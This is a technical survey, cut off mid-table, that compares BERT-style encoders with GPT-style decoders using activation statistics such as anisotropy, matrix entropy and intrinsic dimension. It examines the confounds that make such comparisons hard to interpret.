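# Comparing encoder-only and decoder-only language models by their internal activations

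## What encoder-only and decoder-only models are, and how their activations are measured

Encoder-only and decoder-only models are two kinds of language model built on the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. In an encoder-only model, or encoder, every word of a text can influence how the network represents every other word. In a decoder-only model, or decoder, each word can influence only how the network represents later words. The standard examples are BERT, which Google released in 2018, for encoders and OpenAI's GPT series for decoders. Decoders generate text from left to right and have become the dominant design for large language models, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods. Encoders suit tasks such as classifying a text or labelling its words.

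Both kinds of model turn text into activations, which are vectors (long lists of numbers) that change from one stage of the network to the next. Researchers have computed statistics on these activations and have reported that encoders and decoders differ, sometimes strikingly. It is hard to tell whether the direction of attention causes these differences, and whether they matter for anything the models do.

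### From text to hidden states

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the full procedure as pseudocode. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words such as "ing" and "pre". It also adds special tokens that don't stand for words, such as those that mark where a text begins or ends. BERT has a classification token at the start of every input and a separator token between sentences. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used the final vector of the classification token as a summary of the whole input.

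The model then looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In BERT-base, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, so BERT-base produces 120 hidden states for a ten-token text, not counting the input vectors.

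Between these steps the model normalises its vectors. Layer normalisation takes a single vector, subtracts the average of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Centring is a separate operation that researchers carry out afterwards on a collection of hidden states, subtracting the collection's average vector from every member. It is still needed after layer normalisation if the collection is to be centred on the origin, because the average of layer-normalised vectors can be far from zero.

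Attention is a weighted average. The model computes a query vector **q** for the token it is updating, and a key vector **k** and a value vector **v** for each token in the context. The score of a context token is **q**·**k**/√d, where d is the number of entries in **q**. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

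### Which tokens a token can draw on

The attention mask determines which tokens enter this average. In an encoder the mask is bidirectional, so each token can draw on every token in the sequence. In a decoder it is causal, so the token at position t can draw on the token at position s only if s ≤ t. The model sets the score for each forbidden pair to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

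Take the sentence "They found bats sleeping", with one token per word and no special tokens.

| Word | In an encoder, it can draw on | In a decoder, it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| They | They, found, bats, sleeping | They |
| found | They, found, bats, sleeping | They, found |
| bats | They, found, bats, sleeping | They, found, bats |
| sleeping | They, found, bats, sleeping | They, found, bats, sleeping |

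The third word, "bats", is ambiguous without the fourth, "sleeping". In an encoder, "sleeping" can shift the hidden state for "bats" towards the animal from the first layer on. In a decoder, "sleeping" cannot affect the hidden state for "bats" at any layer, so that state is the same whether the sentence continues with "sleeping" or with "and balls". Only the hidden states of later words can contain the information that resolves the ambiguity. Likewise, the first token of a text has the same hidden states whatever follows it. Averaging over all positions in a decoder therefore mixes vectors based on one token of context with vectors based on hundreds, which does not happen in an encoder.

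The names "encoder-only" and "decoder-only" come from the original transformer, a translation system with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. Each type of model keeps one half. Devlin and colleagues explain in a footnote that the version that uses only left context is called a decoder because it can generate text.

### Two training objectives

Encoders usually learn by masked language modelling (MLM). The training program hides some tokens and the model predicts them from what remains on both sides. *BidirLM* (2026), a project that converts decoders into encoders, writes the loss as

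L(MLM) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the text with the chosen tokens hidden), summed over the hidden positions i.

In the example, the model might receive "They found … sleeping", with a mask token in the gap, and have to assign a high probability to "bats". The mask token is unrelated to the attention mask. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of tokens for prediction. They replaced 80% of those with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. They didn't use the mask token every time because it never appears when people later use the model, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch between training and use.

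Decoders learn by causal language modelling (CLM), the prediction of each token from the ones before it:

L(CLM) = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), summed over positions t.

The four-word sentence yields three predictions: "found" after "They", "bats" after "They found", and "sleeping" after "They found bats". Almost every position provides a training signal, compared with 15% of positions in BERT.

The two objectives also train the last hidden state at a given position to represent different words. At position three, it has to identify the third word in an MLM model and predict the fourth in a CLM model. The final layers would therefore probably differ somewhat even if the models were otherwise identical.

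Encoder-only and decoder-only models therefore differ in both attention mask and training objective, and the two usually change together. Even a controlled comparison may not separate them. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), a study of whether models can recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it, compares next-token prediction under a causal mask with MLM under bidirectional attention. Next-token prediction does not work with bidirectional attention because, as Devlin and colleagues point out, each word could indirectly "see itself" through the other tokens, making the prediction trivial. However, a model can learn to recover hidden tokens under ordinary causal attention. *WeDLM* (2025) does this by reordering the sequence so that each hidden position can still draw on all the visible ones. The mask can also be changed after pre-training. *Adapting Decoder-Based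 Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) starts from Gemma, a Google model pre-trained with a causal mask, and tries both masks during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a model to a task. These designs can begin to separate the effects of the mask and the objective, which a comparison of BERT with GPT-2 cannot do.

### Four statistics

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way:

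cos(**x**, **y**) = **x**·**y** / (‖**x**‖ ‖**y**‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on their directions, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.

Anisotropy is the degree to which a collection of hidden states favours a few shared directions, and two measures of it are in common use. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, took the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different contexts. An average near 0 would mean that the vectors point in all directions evenly, and Ethayarajh read an average near 1 as a sign that they occupy a "narrow cone". Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*,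 instead centred the hidden states, stacked them as the rows of a matrix and computed

σ₁² / Σσᵢ²,

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, from the largest down. This is the share of the total variance that lies along the single direction in which the cloud of points is longest. It runs from 1/d, for a cloud equally wide in all d dimensions, to 1, for a line.

Matrix entropy uses the whole list of shares where the top share uses only the first entry. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, form the matrix **K** = **ZZ**ᵀ from the hidden states **Z**, divide each eigenvalue of **K** by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and in the version they mostly use compute

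S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If a few directions dominate, the entropy S is small, and Skean and colleagues call the representation compressed. Entropy also depends on how the remaining shares are spread, which the top share alone doesn't show. Two shares of 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while one share of 0.5 and ten of 0.05 give 1.84. They apply the formula both to the tokens within a single text (prompt entropy) and to the average vectors of many texts (dataset entropy), and the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

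An example small enough to check by hand uses two clouds of four points in the plane. The offset cloud is round and far from the origin, with points at (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The stretched cloud is long, thin and centred at the origin, with points at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| | Offset cloud, raw | Offset cloud, centred | Stretched cloud, raw or centred |
|---|---|---|---|
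| Average cosine | 0.993 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Top share | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.031 | 0.693 | 0.056 |

The two measures of anisotropy rank these clouds in opposite orders when computed as their proponents compute them, with raw vectors for the average cosine and centred vectors for the top share. By average cosine, the offset cloud is extremely anisotropic (0.993) and the stretched cloud is not anisotropic at all. By top share, the offset cloud is spread as evenly as a plane allows (0.500) and the stretched cloud is nearly a line (0.990). Centring changes both measures and the matrix entropy for the offset cloud. Skean and colleagues' formula for matrix entropy does not centre the vectors, so a low entropy can come from a shared offset as well as from a narrow spread.

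The mean has a large effect in real models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages GPT-2's hidden states for each vocabulary item and finds the centre of these averages. The centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. A typical item lies about 0.8 times that distance from the centre in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), subtracting the mean reduces the average cosine similarity between cluster centres in Pythia-160m, a small open decoder, from 0.362 to 0.002.

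Centring was bound to bring the average cosine close to zero, and *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) gives a one-line proof. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero, and expanding it shows that the dot products between different vectors exactly cancel the squared lengths. If n centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(n − 1) whatever their arrangement, which is −0.333 for four vectors and about −0.001 for a thousand. The average cosine therefore carries almost no information about the cloud's shape after centring, while before centring it largely reflects how far the cloud lies from the origin relative to its width.

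In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) define isotropy as equal variance in every direction. The mean cannot affect this property, so they conclude that average cosine does not measure isotropy at all. Ethayarajh defined isotropy as uniformity of direction as seen from the origin, which an offset does affect. The disagreement is mostly about what "isotropy" means, but readers can't interpret "model A is more anisotropic than model B" without knowing which measure the researchers used and whether they centred the data.

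The remaining statistic, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many dimensions a set of points really fills. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space but is itself two-dimensional. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, need only two distances per point: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. In d dimensions the number of points within a radius r grows as rᵈ, so when d is large a slightly bigger radius is enough to take in another neighbour, and the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ stays close to 1. If the density is roughly constant over that short range, the fraction of points with a ratio below μ is F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, which rearranges to

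d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ.

In practice, one sorts the ratios, calculates F from their ranks, plots −log(1 − F) against log μ, and takes the slope of the best-fit line through the origin. For a single point, *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) sets F to one half, which gives log 2 / log μ. Neighbours at distances 1 and 1.41 then suggest two dimensions, while distances of 1 and 1.07 suggest about ten.

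Centring does not change this estimate, because it does not change the distances between points. Stretching also has little effect. Rudman and colleagues ran a related neighbour-based estimator on two-dimensional point clouds whose variance in one direction was 1, 3 and 75 times that in the other, and got 2.0 each time. Hidden states can therefore be highly anisotropic and still have a high intrinsic dimension.

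The estimate depends on sample size. Facco and colleagues scattered points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. With around 1,000 points they recovered two dimensions, but with many more, neighbouring points were so close together that the noise dominated the distances and the estimate rose. The direction of error also varies. Facco and colleagues report overestimates on Gaussian clouds, while Hadfield found underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. The absolute numbers are less trustworthy than differences between models measured in the same way on the same number of points.

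### What a comparison can be used to claim

Researchers use such statistics to support four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before: that the models differ on the statistic, that the attention mask or training objective caused the difference, that the difference explains something about the models' abilities, and that it matters for safety.

Even showing that the models differ requires matching the texts, the centring and the treatment of special tokens, which studies often fail to do. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) represents a sentence by the classification token in bidirectional models and by the average over all tokens in causal ones, which have no such token. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from how the sentences are represented rather than from the models. Sample size also matters. Rudman and colleagues drew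 250,000 pairs of vectors, found much lower average cosines than earlier studies had, and attributed the discrepancy to those studies' small samples.

A causal claim about two released models has to account for every other difference between them, from training data to tokeniser. The cleanest evidence comes from a matched pair, an encoder and a decoder with the same data, size, tokeniser and training recipe. Even a matched pair differs in both attention mask and training objective, so separating their effects requires a further model that changes only one of them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three levels of claim, which concern associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. *Lost in the Prompt Order*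 (2026) attempts a causal explanation of why models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends on whether the relevant passage comes before or after the question and options. The accuracy gap persists in left-to-right models that do not rely on standard attention alone and nearly vanishes in Dream, a model with bidirectional attention, which makes it likely that left-to-right access is responsible. However, Dream also has a different training objective, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to the mask from this comparison.

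It is hard to infer a network's abilities from its activations, because networks with identical behaviour can have very different activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for two-layer linear networks, where the output is **W**₂**W**₁**x** and the hidden state is **W**₁**x**. Multiplying **W**₁ by any invertible matrix **Q** and **W**₂ by the inverse of **Q** can change the hidden states while leaving the output exactly the same. If **Q** stretches one coordinate tenfold, it turns the centred offset cloud above into the stretched cloud. The top share rises from 0.50 to 0.99 and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06, although the network's abilities are unchanged. Braun and colleagues could also choose weights that arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant.

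Braun and colleagues also show that this freedom has limits. A network whose output must be robust to small random changes in its weights has to adopt representations that reflect the task, and they find the same in simulations of nonlinear networks. Trained transformers may be under similar pressure, which would make their geometry less arbitrary than the linear proof allows. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that similar representations guarantee similar function, but not the reverse. It defines function by what one could extract from the hidden states, whereas Braun and colleagues look at what the network's own output layer does with them. On either account, two models that perform equally well may differ on all four statistics. To show that an ability depends on a statistic, one would have to change that statistic inside a model,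 hold the rest fixed and see the ability change.

To be useful for safety, a link between activations and behaviour has to involve a behaviour that matters, such as refusing a harmful request, and has to hold on untested inputs. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their worked example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, this shows only that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes whether the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts in the experiment, but the effect may disappear under a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal). Average cosine, top share, matrix entropy and intrinsic dimension are even further from establishing such a link, because none of them involves any behaviour.

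## What differs between BERT and GPT-2 besides the direction of attention

Researchers who compare the two kinds of model most often use BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Both have 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the direction of attention. Devlin and colleagues' description of BERT and Radford, Wu and colleagues' description of GPT-2, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, show that the models differ in almost every other respect too.

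| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Bidirectional | Causal |
| Training objective | Masked tokens and next-sentence prediction | Next token |
| Parameters | 110 million | 124 million |
| Training text | BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words) | WebText (about 8 million web documents, 40 GB), without Wikipedia |
| Passes over the text | About 40 | Not disclosed |
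| Tokeniser | WordPiece | Byte-level byte pair encoding |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 entries | 50,257 entries |
| Capital letters | Ignored in the "uncased" version | Kept |
| Longest input | 512 tokens, but 128 for the first 90% of training | 1,024 tokens |
| Sequences per training step | 256 | 512 |
| Special tokens around a text | Classification token at the start, separator at the end | None by default |
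| Vector marking sentence A or B | Added to every token | None |
| Layer normalisation | After each attention or feed-forward step | Before each step, and once more at the end |

The GPT-2 paper gives the parameter count as 117 million, an error that OpenAI later corrected. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card gives 124 million. The layers of GPT-2 and BERT are about equally large, but GPT-2 has more parameters because its vocabulary is larger. Each vocabulary entry takes 768 parameters, so GPT-2's 20,257 extra entries add 15.6 million, slightly more than the whole difference between the models.

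The original GPT, from 2018, would be a better comparison for BERT than GPT-2 is. Devlin and colleagues deliberately kept BERT close to it, and they describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. They also note that BERT's training added Wikipedia to BooksCorpus, used four times as many words per step, and included the special tokens from the start, whereas GPT introduced them at fine-tuning. They attribute most of BERT's advantage to bidirectional attention and its two training tasks, based on experiments that changed these separately. Those experiments measured accuracy, however, and GPT-2 differs from BERT more than the original GPT does, in its training text, vocabulary, input length and normalisation.

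Some rows of the table directly affect activations. In next-sentence prediction, BERT receives two passages and judges from the classification token whether the second really followed the first, which is true half the time. The final model is right in 97% to 98% of cases. Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, yet some comparisons use it as one. BERT also adds the same "sentence A" vector to every token of a single text. This shared offset raises the raw average cosine of the input vectors. BERT normalises the running sum after every step, while GPT-2 normalises only the copy that enters each step, so the sum can grow.

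### Model size

Size is a minor problem for BERT-base and GPT-2 small, but many comparisons set a small encoder against a much larger decoder. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Width alone changes the range that a statistic can take. Matrix entropy, for example, cannot exceed ln d, which is 6.64 nats for a width d of 768 and 7.38 for 1,600. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

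Researchers can also read more information from the hidden states of larger models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same text. It used probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to recover seven properties, such as a word's part of speech or the topic of a text. The probes' scores rose consistently with model size. A second measure, of how compactly the hidden states encode each property, improved with size mainly for properties related to meaning. For grammatical properties, the models ended up at similar values. A large decoder could therefore appear to encode more information about meaning than a small encoder, but no more about grammar, purely because of its size.

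Some differences persist across model sizes. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared transformers with state-space models, which read from left to right but carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The transformers had a much higher top share at both 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both kinds of model predict the next token from earlier ones, so left-to-right prediction is not enough to produce a dominant direction. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also examined Jamba2, a hybrid that contains both kinds of layer. Its top share rose after each attention layer and declined over the state-space layers that followed. Because these layers belong to one model, with the same training text and size, the pattern suggests that attention is the source of the dominant direction. It does not show whether a bidirectional mask would make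 the effect weaker or stronger.

### Training text

About three quarters of the words in BERT's training text came from Wikipedia, whereas Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's. Wikipedia is also a convenient source of test sentences. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that supports both models and takes its test texts from Wikipedia. BERT has an advantage on such texts because it was trained on Wikipedia, possibly on the same passages dozens of times.

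Encoders that share BERT's general design but learned from different text can differ considerably in average cosine, though they do not always do so. *Meaning at the Planck scale* (2024) compares several such encoders on writing about physics. It reports an average cosine just below 0.1 for Astro-HEP-BERT, a model specialised in astrophysics and high-energy physics, and slightly above 0.2 for both the original BERT and PhysBERT, another physics model.

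The frequency of tokens in the text can shape activations. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) collected each token's input vector from many copies of a model saved during training, leaving out the earliest phase, and measured the average distance of these vectors from their centre. In six decoders from the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the vectors of frequent tokens moved much less than those of rare tokens. The correlation between the logarithm of frequency and this distance was about −0.5. In EuroBERT, a family of multilingual encoders, it was about −0.2 for the model with 210 million parameters and about 0.1 for the one with 610 million.

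Bernas and colleagues offer two explanations for this, and their data are not enough to choose between them, so it may not be a difference between encoders and decoders. EuroBERT was trained by masked language modelling with half of the tokens hidden, which may change how often and how strongly training adjusts each vector. Its developers also balanced the languages in its training text, which probably kept the most frequent tokens from dominating as they do in mainly English text. The change from −0.2 to 0.1 within the family suggests that model size may also matter.

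Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to suspect that the weak pattern is specific to EuroBERT. Bernas and colleagues measured how strongly the training signal concentrated in the directions in which activations varied most early in training, relative to an equal number of other directions. For the middle layer late in training, this ratio was 2.3 in the larger EuroBERT, 22 in OLMo-1B, a decoder, and 337 in ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder. ModernCamemBERT does not fit their conclusion that the effect is weaker in encoders, especially EuroBERT. The ratio is a different statistic from the frequency correlation, so this result is not conclusive, but it makes the multilingual balancing, or something else particular to EuroBERT, look more plausible as a cause than masked language modelling in general.

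Even with a firm answer, we could conclude little about hidden states, because the correlation is about how input vectors move during training. A model could have very stable input vectors for frequent tokens and still have widely spread hidden states.

### Random seeds

Each training run starts from random weights and takes the text in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds. They distinguish an artefact, which is one set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. Measurements on the released BERT describe an artefact, whereas claims about encoders concern a procedure. The released BERT also isn't entirely typical. It scored higher than all 25 new runs at recognising duplicate questions and lower than them at answering questions about a passage,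 although small differences in the training set-up may partly explain this.

Random seeds appear to affect a model's answers more than they affect the information in its hidden states. van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and their probes gave similar results across seeds. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and drops in accuracy, and the drops were accompanied by abrupt changes in the singular values of the weight matrices. A research group that trained only one model at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting such a run.

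Models with similar probe scores can still have different geometry. *Context Staircase* (2026), a study of how token embeddings develop from small initial weights, found that changing only the random seed produced visibly different arrangements of the final embeddings. Such rearrangements change which tokens lie close together but can leave the average cosine over all pairs unchanged, so the average may be more stable than the individual cosines.

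Testing whether a gap between BERT and GPT-2 is larger than the variation between seeds requires several runs of each model. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, repeatedly draws random samples of each model's runs and of the test examples, with replacement, and calculates the gap each time. The spread of these gaps shows how much the result depends on the particular runs and examples. BERT seeds have no matching GPT-2 seeds, so the method treats the two sets of runs as independent. The proof covers statistics that are averages over test examples, such as mean prompt entropy. The top share of a pooled collection of hidden states is not such an average, so the proof does not cover it, but Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work more widely.

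Besides the 25 BERTs, researchers can use ten GPT-2 training runs released by the Mistral project, some with 124 million parameters and the others with 355 million. Multiple GPT-2 runs are necessary because a single one may not be typical. With only one, a researcher could show that BERT training reliably gives a different value from that particular GPT-2, but not from GPT-2 training in general.

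### Tokens and words

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz chose models that share a tokeniser, which let them compare hidden states token by token. For each of 10,000 tokens, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other. BERT and GPT-2 can't be compared this way directly, because they split the same sentence into different tokens.

The number of tokens limits matrix entropy. N hidden states can vary along at most N directions, and the entropy is greatest when each direction has an equal share of 1/N:

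S = −N × (1/N) ln(1/N) = ln N.

If one tokeniser divides a sentence into 20 tokens and another divides it into 26, the highest possible entropies are ln 20 = 3.00 and ln 26 = 3.26 nats. The second model's entropy can therefore be 0.26 nats higher because of the tokeniser alone.

Dividing the entropy by ln N gives both models a maximum of 1, but it can introduce the opposite error. For example, the first model might have 20 hidden states of equal length, all at right angles. The second might represent the same 20 words in the same way, except that its tokeniser splits six of them in two and both pieces of a split word have the same hidden state. Six directions then have a share of 2/26 each, and the other fourteen have 1/26 each.

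| Hidden states | Entropy | Entropy divided by ln N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, all at right angles | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 26 tokens, all at right angles | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| 26 tokens, including six identical pairs | 2.94 | 0.90 |

After division, the second model looks 10% more compressed, although it distinguishes the same 20 words. The pieces of real words are somewhere between identical and unrelated, so no simple formula removes the effect.

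Pooling many texts avoids the ceiling of ln N. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used about 500,000 hidden states per layer, far more than the number of dimensions, so the width of the model set the limit instead. They computed entropy from shares of the singular values, while Skean and colleagues used shares of the squared singular values, but the ceiling is the same. Tokenisation still affects pooled states in other ways. For example, if a tokeniser splits rare words into many pieces, those words contribute more points.

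Comparing whole words gives both models the same number of points, but finding those words among the tokens can be difficult. GPT-2's tokeniser can include the preceding space in a token, so a word at the start of a text and the same word later on may have different vocabulary entries. Marques and colleagues therefore locate each word by its character positions in the original text instead of searching for matching tokens.

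When a tokeniser splits a word into several pieces, the researcher has to choose one piece's hidden state or combine them. Marques and colleagues use the first piece. In a decoder this loses information, because if the tokeniser splits "sleeping" into "sleep" and "ing", the hidden state for "sleep" cannot depend on "ing". The hidden state for the last piece can depend on the whole word in both kinds of model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use the last token for the names and phrases in their factual tests.

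Averaging the pieces uses all of them, but it can raise the average cosine. Suppose that every hidden state is the sum of a shared offset **m** and an individual part of length s, and that the individual parts are at right angles to the offset and to each other. The cosine between two tokens is then

‖**m**‖² / (‖**m**‖² + s²).

Averaging k pieces leaves the offset as it is but divides the squared length of the individual part by k, so the cosine between two such averages is

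‖**m**‖² / (‖**m**‖² + s²/k).

If ‖**m**‖ and s are equal, the cosine is 0.50 for one-piece words, 0.67 for two-piece words and 0.75 for three-piece words. The effect will usually be smaller in practice, since the pieces of a word have much in common. Still, the model whose tokeniser splits more words will tend to look more anisotropic. The simplest precaution is to use only words that both tokenisers leave whole, but this excludes most rare words.

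Tokenisation also determines how often each token occurs, and one theory is that anisotropy comes from the many rare tokens in a typical vocabulary. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) tested this with models that build their representations from characters, which should not suffer from rare tokens in the same way. These models were also anisotropic, as were transformers trained on images and audio. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe earlier work on character-level models that found the same. Rare tokens are therefore not necessary for anisotropy, but they may still affect its strength and contribute to the gap between BERT and GPT-2. Measuring their effect would require training the same network on the same text with two tokenisers.

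### Position in the text

In a 20-token text, each hidden state in an encoder can draw on all 20 tokens. A hidden state in a decoder can draw on 10.5 tokens on average, and on far fewer for the first few words.

Marques and colleagues' toolkit collects occurrences of words with several meanings, such as "current" in physics, finance and geography, and measures how far apart the hidden states for the different meanings are. If "current" is often near the start of a sentence, a decoder has little context at that point and will separate the meanings poorly. Marques and colleagues caution that a lower score for a decoder does not show that it is less sensitive to context unless the researcher has controlled for the word's position.

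Unlike differences in training text or tokenisation, the position effect results from the attention mask, so it is part of what the comparison is about. But its size depends on the length of the test texts. In a 20-token sentence, half of a decoder's hidden states draw on ten tokens or fewer, compared with only 2% in a 500-token document. Two studies of the same models could therefore report quite different gaps because one used sentences and the other used documents.

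Researchers can reduce the effect by comparing words at the same position and placing the informative context before them. In "Asleep in the cave were bats", both kinds of model can use the whole sentence to interpret "bats". The decoder still computed its hidden states for the earlier words without access to the later ones, and a comparison should try to isolate this effect of the mask.

Positions need to be matched carefully when comparing BERT and GPT-2. BERT's classification token takes the first position and shifts every word along by one. The models' maximum lengths also differ, and Marques and colleagues' software truncates each text and drops the words past the cut-off. If each model's own maximum were the cut-off, GPT-2's sample would include words from the second half of its 1,024-token window that BERT's sample lacks. Limiting both models to 512 tokens solves this, but a limit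 of 128 is safer for this pair because BERT trained on sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of its steps, so it was trained much less on later positions.

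## Average cosine similarity in BERT and GPT-2

Ethayarajh's 2019 study found that the hidden states of two unrelated words point in almost the same direction in GPT-2's last layer but not in BERT's. This is the best-known geometric difference between the two models. Later work traced most of the similarity in GPT-2 to a few of the 768 coordinates in each hidden state. The original measurement is still valid, but it is weaker evidence about encoders and decoders in general than it first seemed.

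### Ethayarajh's measurements

Ethayarajh studied how much a word's hidden state depends on its context. The models were the cased version of BERT-base, the 12-layer GPT-2, and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks instead of attention. The test sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, where the same words appear in different sentences. Ethayarajh used only words that appeared in at least five different contexts.

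The study used three measures, calculated separately for each layer. Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's hidden states in different sentences, and it is 1 if context has no effect. Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between each word in a sentence and the sentence's mean vector. Maximum explainable variance is the share of variance in a single word's hidden states that the first principal component explains. If it were high, one fixed vector could replace most of the word's context-dependent vectors.

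These values are hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated words are. A self-similarity of 0.95 suggests that context matters little if unrelated words have a cosine near 0, but if their cosine is 0.99, a word's own occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline from each measure. For the two similarity measures, the baseline was the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different contexts. For the explainable variance, it was the share of variance explained by the first principal component of randomly chosen words' vectors. Each estimate used 1,000 sampled words.

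In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words, used as a baseline, was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT's average was lower and also tended to rise with depth, but it dropped sharply from layer 11 to layer 12. ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, was the only layer of any model where the word vectors had no clear shared direction.

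Corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0. Some of the lowest values belonged to words such as "the", "of" and "to", which have few meanings but occur in many kinds of context. Ethayarajh concluded that the models do not simply choose from a fixed list of senses for each word. The explainable variance was consistent with this. After correction, a single vector accounted for less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states on average, in every layer of every model. Without the correction, the figure for GPT-2 was about 30% in layers 2 to 11. Since anisotropy accompanied sensitivity to context in all three models, Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent in contextualisation, or at least a by-product of it.

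The models differed most in intra-sentence similarity. After correction, words in the same sentence became more alike in deeper layers of ELMo and less alike in deeper layers of BERT, though still above the baseline. In GPT-2, they were about as alike as random words. Ethayarajh did not determine whether the architecture was responsible.

The BERT result is weaker than it looks, because the baseline does not match the measure. Intra-sentence similarity compares each word with a mean that includes the word itself, whereas the baseline compares two separate words. If n vectors of equal length all have cosine b with one another, the cosine of each with their mean is

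√((1 + (n − 1)b) / n).

For ten words and b = 0.4, this is 0.68. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.28, even though the words in the sentence are no more alike than random words. BERT's corrected values were mostly above 0.20, so the mismatch could account for much of them.

### Outlier dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, investigated which coordinates the high cosines come from. The cosine of two vectors **u** and **v** is a sum with one term, uᵢvᵢ / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖), for each coordinate i. Averaging each term over many pairs of tokens therefore shows how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine.

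A single coordinate can account for nearly all of the average cosine similarity. Suppose two vectors each have a squared length of 1 and their dot product is 0, so their cosine is 0. If both vectors also have a value of 3 in one additional coordinate, the dot product becomes 3 × 3 = 9 and each squared length becomes 1 + 9 = 10, so the cosine rises to 0.9. Researchers call a coordinate with such large values across many tokens an outlier dimension or, in Timkey and van Schijndel's term, a rogue dimension.

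The study examined four models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates each: BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. RoBERTa is a later encoder that keeps BERT's design but changes its training recipe, and XLNet learns to predict tokens in many different orders. The study used 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128, and sampled 500,000 token pairs. The table lists the two layers of each model with the highest average cosine similarity, and the percentage of that average that comes from the three coordinates that contribute most.

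| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
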